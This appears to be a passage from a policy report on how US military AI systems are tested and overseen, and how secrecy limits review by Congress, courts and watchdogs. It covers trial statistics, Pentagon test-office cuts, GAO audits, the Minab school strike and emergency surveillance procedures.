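If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A model that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 trials about one time in 20, and an army that used it 5,000 times should expect about 50 failures. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials without a failure are not enough to rule out 1%.

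| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 5,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 500 |
| 60 | about 5% | 250 |
| 300 | about 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 5 |

A commander who cuts the test from 300 trials to 60 therefore learns much less about the model's failure rate, even if the model passes both tests. A single error in 300 trials raises the upper bound on that rate to about 1.6%, or 79 failures in 5,000 uses.

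These figures are also optimistic, because military trials are rarely independent. If the 300 vehicles come from ten drone flights, vehicles seen on the same flight share the same light, dust and camera angle. In the extreme case, where the model gets every vehicle on a flight right or every one wrong, the army has effectively run ten trials and the bound is about 26%.

The formula also doesn't correct for testing in the wrong place. Suppose that 285 of the 300 vehicles stood in open country and 15 in a town. For towns alone, 15 trials without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 18%. If the fighting moves into a city, the commander needs that figure, not the 1% bound for all 300 vehicles. An enemy makes this worse by looking for conditions in which the model fails and creating more of them, so the failure rate in a war may be higher than it was on the test range.

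A retrained model is strictly a new model and has not been tested. Testers can run the old 300 pictures through it in minutes, but if the developers have been correcting the model against those same pictures, another perfect score is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. And if developers try ten versions that each fail 1% of the time, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one will pass all 300 trials. A reader who hears only about the version that passed will overestimate its reliability.

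An army at war may have good reason to use a model before it has completed 3,000 trials. A tired analyst may misidentify more than one vehicle in a hundred, in which case a model with a 1% failure rate could save lives. But the army would have to test its analysts under the same conditions to know whether the model makes fewer errors.

### Reasons for secrecy, and what it costs

The department has good reasons to classify some results. If it published that the model misses tanks under wet camouflage netting, enemy crews would start wetting their nets. Such a weakness is worse than a flaw in a single gun because every copy of the model shares it until engineers retrain and retest the model. A detailed test report can also reveal what the cameras can see, and the testers' choice of decoys may show how much American intelligence knows about the enemy's equipment.

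Other facts about a test would help an enemy much less. A reader could learn a good deal from how many trials there were, how many flights they drew on, how many earlier versions failed and whether anyone outside the programme ran the test. An overall failure rate is a harder case, since an enemy might use it to decide whether to buy decoys. The department could reasonably withhold that rate and still release the number of trials.

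When the department classifies everything about a test, outside researchers can't repeat it. Repetition is especially useful for AI because small scoring choices, such as whether to count a half-hidden lorry, can change the result. Few people can check the test from inside, because they need clearance, knowledge of machine learning and a secure place to work. Bot Mutiny reported that a Marine Corps office told GAO the department's responsible-AI tools were not available in its classified environment. Staff there may have had fewer aids for checking secret systems than ordinary ones.

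Secrecy can also make the test data differ from the data in the field. A company without access to a classified sensor has to develop its model on commercial satellite pictures or simulated ones, which may differ from the real feed in sharpness, angle or colour. Operational testing with the real sensor should expose the difference, but a unit in a hurry is likely to shorten that test.

### Cuts to the operational test office

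When test results are secret, outsiders depend on someone independent inside the Defense Department to review them. Congress created the operational test office for this purpose in 1983, after scandals over rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, not to the services that buy the weapons.

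On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to drop any work the law did not require. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited the office to 30 civilian posts, with at most one senior executive. The plan also allowed 15 military staff, and the department expected it to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

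Counts of the office's staff before the cut vary. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Military Times counted 94 staff, 82 of them civilians and 12 military members. The breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts. The counts probably cover different dates or kinds of post, but by any of them the cut reduced the civilian total to 30.

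| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026, the office had grown by half as it regained posts, mostly in space and cyber. Land warfare, the area most likely to cover the Army's loitering munition, gained only one post. No area is specifically for AI, although the office acknowledged in its 2023 plan that it needed updated guidance for testing AI-enabled systems.

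Over the same period, the number of weapon programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173. Breaking Defense reported that some of the removed programmes had ended or merged with others, and that the office had decided it no longer needed to watch some of them. Staff told the auditors that they still had too many programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. One of the gaps was in electronic warfare, which includes jamming, the problem that made the Army want an autonomous munition in the earlier example.

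Hegseth argued that the office had duplicated other people's work and slowed the delivery of weapons. His argument has some merit, since the services run their own operational tests, and GAO accepted that the changes had streamlined some processes. But the services have an interest in the results of those tests, because they want the weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reported that the office's staff had warned that the cuts raised the risk of soldiers receiving weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". This warning is the staff's judgement rather than a count of faulty weapons, which would be difficult to make because it would miss undocumented faults.

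Because of the cuts, the office lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder for staff to oversee classified systems. It also lost access to test data for about two months because the department stopped work on a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that stored the data. GAO suggested considering whether the department should hold its own data, and whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes.

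By the end of July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross protested and demanded an explanation in a letter that Senator Warren's office (2026) released in August, as Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The law they cited requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any report that is classified or otherwise restricted. It is less clear that the law requires the department to post that version online, though the lawmakers wrote that Congress had always intended the public to see it. The removed reports were already unclassified, so protecting secrets from an enemy does not explain their removal.

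### Whether testing causes the delays

GAO's December 2025 audit only partly supports Hegseth's complaint about slow testing. The department expected 79 of its major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from about 10 years for a similar group in 2019. Programme officials often blame delays on problems found during testing. GAO attributed much of the delay to earlier plans that assumed weapons would perform better than they did. Because testing reveals these planning mistakes, it appears to cause the delay.

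The auditors compared the department's test policies with four practices of fast commercial developers. These companies involve testers early, test in repeated short rounds, use detailed digital models of the product and keep asking users for feedback. The department's policies for major programmes and for the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and quick fielding, largely did not reflect these practices. Its policies for software and for urgent wartime needs reflected them more closely.

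As written, the department's emergency route has some of its better testing rules. A unit that needs the target-recognition model within weeks could have testers work alongside the developers from the start and have soldiers report errors after each version. This would take less time than one large test at the end and catch more errors. But GAO reviewed documents from eight selected programmes and found no evidence that they had put the relevant practices into effect.

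The middle tier is more worrying. Test office staff told GAO that the services could use it to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. As of February 2026, the test office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to figures that Senator Warren's office took from the audit. A service could use this route for an AI system without declaring an emergency or requesting a waiver.

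GAO made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, it was the Navy that rejected the one, which called for written agreements for getting regular feedback from users. By the August letter, eight months after the audit, the department had carried out none of the recommendations. In November 2025, the month before GAO published the audit, Hegseth had issued a memorandum that called for less test oversight and more adaptable testing.

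### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

For its October 2026 audit of AI, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department from June to August 2025: its five military services, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The auditors asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

The auditors asked about the department's six responsible-AI tenets, which come from a 2021 memorandum and cover areas including oversight, verification and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026) that the department expected staff to implement the tenets but had never made them a formal instruction. Projects therefore don't need a waiver to ignore them.

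Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems' outputs after deployment, while the other seven expected monitoring, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). All ten projects had taken at least one step towards the governance tenet.

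The six projects that reported risks are not necessarily the worst. Their teams at least looked for risks, and the four that reported none may have safer systems or may have looked less hard. The answers about monitoring are more troubling, because only monitoring can catch failures that the tests missed. However, some projects were at an early stage, so officials might not have known how systems would be monitored because nobody had decided yet.

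Ten projects are also too few to describe the whole department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026 and probably had more. The auditors did not pick the ten at random, and GAO warned against generalising. Even in a random sample, three answers out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 7% to 65% of all projects. The officials were describing their own work, and they answered about five months before Hegseth told the department to move faster in his January 2026 strategy. The survey shows that these gaps existed in some projects, but not how common they were or whether they have since grown.

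The auditors' evidence on the department's own oversight staff does not depend on the sample. In 2022 the department listed 64 tasks needed to put the tenets into practice, and 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to hire more. A council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department had problems in that period that they thought the council could have helped with. The council still has no charter. The department agreed to write one and to deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October, NPR reported.

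In August 2025 the department also moved its chief AI office, which contains this division, under the research under secretary. The office had previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, according to GAO. The under secretary now oversees developmental testing, the office that promotes AI and the office charged with making it responsible. The Barrier Removal Board, which can waive rules that slow AI down, is also part of the under secretary's organization. An objection to a rushed test could pass through all of these offices and reach only one senior official.

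Hegseth argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That may be right in some cases, but the department can't compare the two without testing how often a system fails. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, who would equate responsible AI with AI that works in operations. On that view, weak testing harms soldiers as much as civilians.

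### Testing under NSPM-11

NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, requires agencies to implement "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treats this clause as a departure from the administration's earlier guidance. The clause applies across the "national security enterprise", so it covers AI models used by analysts as well as AI in weapons.

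The memorandum does not specify who must run the tests, how many trials are enough or what failure rate is acceptable, and it does not require anyone independent of the programme to review the results. The tests must assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, a list that draws heavily on computer security. The White House defined reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions". A target-recognition model could meet that definition in open country and still confuse a bus with a launcher in a town. The memorandum defines robustness as holding up in varied circumstances, including unintended ones, and makes it a separate requirement for how agencies design or choose their AI.

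The Secretary of Defense, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing national security AI by 3 October 2026. Officials also had to draw up a strategy for managing AI risk by the same date. A plan for computing facilities, due a month earlier, was to include a test range for national security AI if Congress funded it.

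A shared method would be an improvement because it could set how testers count independent trials and require separate results for towns and open country. One service could then trust another's test without repeating it. But under the memorandum, the officials write the methods "at appropriate classification levels" and publish them only "where appropriate". The case for secrecy is stronger for results than for methods, since a rule that testers must report the number of flights reveals no weakness in any system. If the methods are secret too, a researcher cannot tell whether a model that "passed" went through 30 trials or 3,000.

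### Classified tests of commercial models

Governments also test the commercial models that many military systems are built on. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this in the United States, and the AI Security Institute does it in Britain. Both mainly test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. In late 2024, under their earlier names, they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published reports on both. Earlier that year, the British institute had published results for five models without naming them, so readers could see how it tested but not which company's model had which weaknesses.

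Some of this testing has to be secret because the questions themselves are sensitive. For example, a tester has to know nuclear weapons secrets to check whether a model gives them away. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, began testing Claude in a classified setting in 2024. Most of Anthropic's engineers could not have read the full results, so the agency gave the company a list of warning signs that people without clearance could use. Anthropic built a filter from the list, but the public still could not check the findings.

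President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on national security AI directed the Energy Department and the NSA to build up classified testing of nuclear and cyber risks. NSPM-11, which replaced it, gives both agencies other work on AI security but does not mention the Commerce Department's center. The Arms Control Association reported that a separate executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the NSA a role in decisions about the most capable commercial models.

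These evaluations cannot replace the Army's own tests. A nuclear specialist's test of whether a model reveals weapon designs does not show whether it can tell a tank from a tractor, and the Army may have retrained the model since that test. A unit that receives a commercial model with a good government evaluation still has to test it with the unit's own cameras, on the kind of ground where the unit will fight.

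## What secrecy keeps from legislatures, courts and the public

If a military unit skips testing an AI system because fighting has started, its commander will know, but perhaps nobody else will. Members of Congress, judges, watchdogs and the public each have legal ways to find out what a government did with AI in an emergency. Those methods work fairly well for an agency that handles floods and much less well for an army, partly for good reasons.

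### What the department must tell Congress

Congress has included three reporting requirements on autonomous weapons in its recent defence authorisation acts, the annual laws that set military policy. The Congressional Research Service summarises these requirements.

| Act for fiscal year | What the Secretary of Defense must send | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, section 251 | A description of any change to Directive 3000.09, with the reasons | 30 days |
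| 2025, section 1066 | A comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through 31 December 2029 |
| 2026, section 1061 | Notice of any waiver issued under Directive 3000.09 | None given in the summary |

The first two go to the congressional defence committees, which are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each house. A senator who works on foreign relations or civil liberties has no right to a copy.

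All three duties concern either the directive or lethal autonomous weapons. The combat unit's target-recognition model is neither a lethal autonomous weapon nor subject to senior review, so the Army could use it untested throughout a war without having to notify Congress. A waiver for the loitering munition would require a notice, but it could arrive after the munition was first used in battle.

M-25-21 requires civilian waivers to be reported to OMB, which is part of the president's own office, but not to Congress. On paper, lawmakers therefore have a stronger right to hear about a waived weapons review than about a waived flood test. But they can do more with a civilian waiver once they have it, such as question the officer at a public hearing or show the justification to a statistician. If the department classifies a notice about a weapon, members must read it in a secure room, and only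 staff with the right clearance can help them understand it.

Special access programmes shrink the audience further. These classified programmes admit only people on their own access lists, so a top-secret clearance is not enough. Section 119 of title 10 of the US Code requires the Defense Department to notify the defence committees at least 30 days before it starts such a programme and to report on these programmes every year. If the Secretary decides that including certain information in the report would harm national security, he may give it only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. The other members may then vote on a budget that pays for a weapon they do not know about. If the Army developed the munition's update inside such a programme, the notice of a waived review would presumably go to the same few people.

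British ministers have no comparable statutory duty to report a hurried weapon approval. The Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentary committee with routine access to secrets, oversees the intelligence agencies and generally may not examine ongoing operations.

### Information requests and AI inventories

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask an American agency for its records, and the agency normally has 20 working days to decide. A resident who asked for the flood model's waiver and test plan would probably receive most of both, with the supplier's trade secrets and some internal advice blacked out.

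The law's first exemption lets the department withhold anything it has properly classified about the target-recognition model. Another covers information that a separate statute protects. The department must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from the secret parts, so it could release a test report with the failure rate hidden and the number of trials visible. If officials have classified the number of trials too, the reader gets neither figure. A requester can sue, and a judge may read the document in private, but judges usually accept a detailed sworn explanation from the official who withheld it instead.

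An agency may refuse to say whether a record exists if the answer would reveal a secret. Someone who asks how many times the Deputy Secretary has waived senior review could get that reply whether the number is zero or ten.

A British ministry that relies on the defence exemption in the Freedom of Information Act 2000 must show that release would be likely to harm defence, and must then weigh that harm against the public interest in release. The American exemption for classified records does not require this weighing. However, Britain gives absolute protection to information from its intelligence agencies and special forces, which may well be early users of military AI.

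People can't ask for records about a system unless they suspect it exists. Civilian agencies' public AI inventories help people learn about such systems, but they leave out the Defense Department, which has kept its own list. That list was meant to inform Congress and the department's decision makers, but when GAO examined it in 2022, it left out classified activities. At that time, secrecy, or at least incomplete record-keeping, kept a full picture from insiders as well as the public.

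Officials promised to deal with the omission in later phases. GAO closed its recommendation after the department sent OMB a high-level roadmap for listing its AI investments, but that plan does not establish that a complete classified inventory exists now. Another recommendation from the same audit, to define AI responsibilities within the department, was still open in August 2026, when officials estimated that they would finish by April 2027.

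Once the high-risk rules in the European Union's AI Act apply, authorities must register police, migration and border systems in a part of the EU database that is open to the European Commission and certain national regulators but not to the public. A traveller flagged by one of these systems can't use the database to find out which one, but regulators outside the police will know that it exists. Purely military systems are exempt from registration.

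### Lawsuits

To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court could remedy. Secrecy can make this impossible to show. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law because they believed the government was intercepting their calls. The Supreme Court dismissed the case 5–4 because they could not prove the interception, and the government did not have to tell them whether it was happening. Someone selected for surveillance by a secret AI system would face the same difficulty. Anthropic did not face it, because the government had named the company publicly.

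People harmed by a civilian system usually know that something has happened to them. In Idaho, disabled adults sued after the state cut their Medicaid support and refused to disclose the formula behind the cuts. A federal judge made the state reveal the formula, and in 2016 ruled that the state had denied the plaintiffs due process. The formula was far simpler than a modern AI model, but the plaintiffs were able to examine it because they had received letters about the cuts.

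If a plaintiff does have standing, the government may invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A bomber carrying secret electronic equipment had crashed on a test flight, and the widows of three civilian engineers asked for the accident report. The Court let the Air Force withhold the report without any judge having read it.

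A daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report in 2000. It described poor maintenance, and the families argued that it contained no secrets about the equipment. An appeals court refused to reopen the case because it found no fraud. It reasoned that details of the aircraft itself might have helped an enemy at the time. Both views of the report may be right, since a military document can contain both real secrets and embarrassing mistakes, and the privilege lets officials withhold both.

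Judges also defer to the armed forces on who and what to attack. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the government linked to chemical weapons. Its owners sued, saying the intelligence was wrong. In 2010 the full D.C. Circuit dismissed their case, holding that only the elected branches could decide whether the strike had been a mistake. Judge Janice Rogers Brown accepted the same rule in a 2017 case about a drone strike in Yemen, but she called congressional oversight "a joke" and complained that nobody else was overseeing such strikes either.

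Immunity is another barrier, because the law that lets people claim damages from the federal government excludes claims over combat activities in wartime and injuries abroad. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, relatives sued the government and companies that helped build the ship's computerised air-defence system. An appeals court dismissed all the claims in 1992, so no trial examined what the system had shown the crew.

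British courts have been slightly more open to lawsuits over military decisions. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court let the families of soldiers killed in Iraq pursue claims about the soldiers' equipment and training, reasoning that not all decisions made far from the battlefield deserved immunity. Decisions about testing an AI model are also made far from the battlefield. The ruling concerned British soldiers, however, and foreign civilians would have a harder case.

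### Inspectors general and other watchdogs

Each large American department has an inspector general, an internal auditor who also reports to Congress. Inspectors general with clearance can read material that courts and journalists cannot, which makes them the most promising check on secret AI. But the Secretary of Defense may stop his inspector general from pursuing an audit that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if he judges this necessary for national security. The inspector general must then inform Congress within 30 days. Most civilian department heads have no such power, but the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes the federal disaster agency, does.

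In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, including the one at the Defense Department. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful because Trump had not given Congress the 30 days' notice and reasons that the law requires, but she did not reinstate anyone. The Defense Department's office kept working, and in December 2025 it reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth had broken department policy by sending details of a planned strike over Signal, a commercial messaging app. Its staff could therefore still criticise the Secretary in public, but they did so knowing that their previous chief had been dismissed.

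Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to review counterterrorism programmes, and its members can see classified material. Because it covers privacy and counterterrorism, it would have been a natural reviewer of secret AI surveillance, though not of military targeting. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it with one member when it needs three for a quorum. Without a quorum, it cannot open new investigations or issue reports as a board.

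The department's civilian-harm staff are closer to targeting. An Associated Press investigation, reproduced by Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian deaths in war, described deep cuts under Hegseth to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The department set up the center at Congress's direction in late 2022. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the reporters that the cuts had stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists, which record hospitals, schools, mosques and other protected sites. He said people in the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date. A flood agency has no equivalent office and probably doesn't need one, since the people it fails can complain to it directly.

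GAO can audit the Defense Department, as it did for its October 2026 report on AI, but it cannot force an agency to hand over records on activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence. The department also decides which parts of an audit the public may read.

### Reading an empty record

All these limits leave gaps in what outsiders know, and a gap can have several explanations. The replacement for the 2024 framework, for example, may be in force but unpublished, or it may not exist. The difference matters for accountability because a soldier can be disciplined for breaking an unpublished rule, but not when there is no rule to break.

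Blanks about harm are just as ambiguous. Suppose that an untested model has a 20% chance of causing a serious error during an operation, and that the public would hear about such an error with probability r. If the public then hears nothing, the chance that an error happened anyway is

0.2 × (1 − r) / (1 − 0.2 × r)

An agency's clean record is evidence of safety only if people would have heard about its failures. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an error occurred. If an error had a 90% chance of becoming public, as it might in a flooded town full of reporters and angry residents, the absence of reports lowers the chance of a hidden error to about 2%. If an error had only a 10% chance of becoming public, the absence of reports lowers it to about 18%.

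Even when the military admits harming a civilian, the public may not learn whether AI helped to choose the target. In 2024 a senior technology official at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said publicly that Maven had helped to identify the targets of particular air strikes there. According to Airwars, this was the first such statement about individual strikes. The department later acknowledged one civilian casualty from them, but the two disclosures don't show whether Maven identified the place where that person was hit.

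### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American campaign against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and put the highest credible total at 168. Munitions experts who examined photographs of fragments from the site identified a Tomahawk cruise missile. The United States is the only participant in the war known to have Tomahawks. The school, which had a website with photographs of its pupils, stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound. It had once been part of the compound, but satellite pictures show that it was walled off between 2013 and 2016.

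American officials have said very little on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified in May that of 39 reported incidents his staff had examined, only the one in Minab "correlated with a US strike". He called the site an active Revolutionary Guard base and would not confirm that American forces were responsible. In June, however, President Trump told reporters, "I don't think it was us". Airwars' record, last updated in October, lists no deaths conceded by the United States.

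Unnamed officials have said far more. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) carried Washington Post reporting that the school was on an American target list and that planners may have mistaken it for a military site. Officials told The New York Times in March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had labelled the building a school as early as seven years before, but the people who developed targets had not received that information.

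A former Pentagon official blamed the strike on staff cuts at the civilian-harm office. Most of those seven years came before the cuts, so the cuts cannot fully explain the failure to pass on the label. But an up-to-date no-strike list could still have revealed the mistake, and the cuts made such a list less likely.

Whether AI played any part is unknown. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reported that, according to senior officials, the military relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets in the campaign and to help choose the weapons. This system, built by Palantir, is a wider planning program that combines images, intelligence and document summaries produced by Claude. The officials were describing the whole campaign and did not say that Maven had suggested the school as a target.

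Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected ordinary human error. Albergotti (2026) went further in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said a fixed compound like this one would normally come from a list that analysts had built over many years, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. People would check the list again in the last day or two before a strike, and could request a computer comparison of old and new satellite pictures if anything looked odd. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone requested that comparison in this case.

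This is good evidence of how the military usually handles such targets, but weaker evidence of what happened to this one, and the headline overstates what the sources knew. Human error and the software may also both have played a part. If analysts left a wrong label in a database and Maven then displayed it, people made the mistake and the software spread it.

Later changes to Maven fit that account but do not confirm it. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), summarising Bloomberg's reporting, described dozens of post-strike changes that help Maven flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Pentagon officials stressed that Maven does not select targets by itself, and it still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. The department might have made these changes because Maven had passed on the wrong label, or because Maven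 was a convenient place to add a check.

Test figures would not settle the question either. Air Force Times cited Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions. Those figures measure how well objects are recognised in pictures, so even if accurate, they may have nothing to do with a building that was already on a list.

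To find out, someone would need to know when an analyst last checked the building, whether Maven proposed or ranked it, what the screen showed about its age and use, and who approved the strike. A waiver would also help. The 2024 framework was still in force on the day of the strike, so an official should have signed one if the military was using Maven for a high-impact purpose without the required tests. Nobody has published such a waiver. Maven may have passed every test, the waiver may be secret, or the department may never have classed Maven as high-impact.

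### Who has seen the Minab inquiry

After the preliminary inquiry, Cooper ordered a fuller one under a general from outside Central Command. This second inquiry takes sworn statements and can lead to discipline. According to KEYT, an American television station, lawmakers say the general submitted a first version of the findings in April and Central Command then held on to it. If so, the command under investigation controlled what happened to the findings.

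In March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth to ask, among other things, how far the military was using AI in its strikes on Iran. Representative Sara Jacobs, who led a letter from over half of her party's House members about the strike on a school in Iran, said in May that the only answer had been that an investigation was under way. In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account within a week. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official also said an investigation was under way.

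Some senators then tried to use the budget to force disclosure. *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (Stassis, 2026) describes a provision in the Senate's defence bill that would restrict Hegseth's travel money until the department released information on this strike and others. Control of spending is Congress's strongest tool against secrecy, but withholding travel money puts little pressure on a department at war.

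In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that senior officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November congressional elections. DeCamp writes for Antiwar.com, which campaigns against American wars, but the claim about timing comes from Bloomberg.

Outside bodies have reached conclusions without the department's records. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the preliminary findings already showed a violation of the laws of war, because the military had not taken all feasible precautions. In September, experts commissioned by the UN's top human rights body found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes, including this one (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). That standard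 is much lower than the standard of proof in a criminal trial. Without the targeting records, such experts can judge the result of the strike better than they can judge what its planners knew or what information they got from their software.

If the families sued, they would have an obvious injury, so standing would be their smallest obstacle. But a judge would probably dismiss the suit, based on the Sudanese factory case and the immunity for wartime combat, before seeing any targeting records.

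### The case for secrecy

The department has real reasons to keep parts of the Minab inquiry secret. A full report would describe how planners build target lists, how often they check them and which sensors they use. If Iran learned that American databases were years out of date, it could move missiles into buildings still listed as harmless. Witnesses may also speak more freely in private, and an early release could be unfair to an officer facing discipline.

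Like the United States, Iran is hiding information. It cut off the internet on the first day of the war and kept out most foreign journalists, and families feared punishment for talking to the press. Amnesty International accused the Iranian authorities of exploiting the victims' families for propaganda. An American official might reasonably worry about how those authorities would use an unfinished report.

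Closed briefings are meant to let lawmakers oversee secret uses of AI. Officials can show them satellite pictures, database entries and the model's output, and lawmakers can ask questions whose answers would help an enemy if made public. Experienced members may catch a weak explanation, but they cannot take the material to an outside machine-learning expert who lacks clearance or tell voters what they learned.

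The briefings also have to take place and include the findings. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who sits on both the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, told the Associated Press in the summer that Congress had not received enough information about the bombing. Closed briefings are meant for members like him. The need to keep the findings secret from Iran does not explain withholding them from him or waiting for an election.

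Past cases suggest that the department can protect secrets and still account for a mistake. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Commanders admitted responsibility within days. Almost seven months later the department published about 3,000 pages of the inquiry, with the secret parts blacked out, and announced that it had disciplined 16 people. In August 2021 a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul. The department admitted its mistake in less than a month, though only after journalists had visited the site and disputed its first account, and it punished nobody.

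Internal discipline is a serious check, because an officer who expects a sworn inquiry has good reason to look at the photograph again. But it deals with individuals, one incident at a time. If the wrong label in Minab was one of hundreds, and Maven was also showing the others to planners, an inquiry could punish the right officer and leave the other errors uncorrected.

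## Ways to review secret or urgent uses afterwards

The Minab inquiry began after people had died, and its investigators had to rely on whatever records the planners had kept. Intelligence agencies in the United States and Britain follow a stricter procedure for some urgent surveillance. They may start without a judge's approval, but a judge reviews the case in secret soon afterwards and can order them to stop.

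### Emergency surveillance

In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally requires an order from a special court before an agency taps the communications of a suspected foreign agent inside the country. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister issues an interception warrant and a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must approve it. Both laws have a procedure for urgent cases.

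| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start | The Attorney General or a designated deputy, who must tell a judge at the time | A minister who believes the need is urgent |
| Deadline | The government must apply to the court within seven days | The commissioner must decide by the end of the third working day after issue |
| If the judge refuses | Surveillance stops. The government may not use the material in any proceeding, and may not otherwise use information about Americans without their consent, unless it points to a threat of death or serious injury | The warrant lapses. The commissioner can order the agency to destroy the material, or restrict how it uses it |
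| Figures on urgent cases | The government reports them to congressional committees twice a year, but the public sees them only occasionally | The Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes statistics every year |

Congress has extended the American deadline from 24 hours in 1978 to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. The British deadline is measured in working days, so an urgent warrant issued on the Thursday before a bank holiday weekend can run until the following Wednesday before a judge decides. An urgent warrant also expires after its fifth working day unless a commissioner approves its renewal.

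Unlike the EU's 24-hour procedure for face-matching, FISA normally requires the court to notify any American named in the application if it refuses an emergency wiretap. The government can ask the court to postpone the notice and eventually to drop it.

Emergency use can grow very quickly. Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Senate that he had signed more than 170 emergency authorisations in 2002, over three times as many as in the previous 23 years combined. There is no comparable public series on how often judges later refused them. The court reported that in 2018 it refused 30 of the 1,318 FISA applications, urgent or not, refused 42 in part and modified 261. Refusals are also a small share of the total in Britain.

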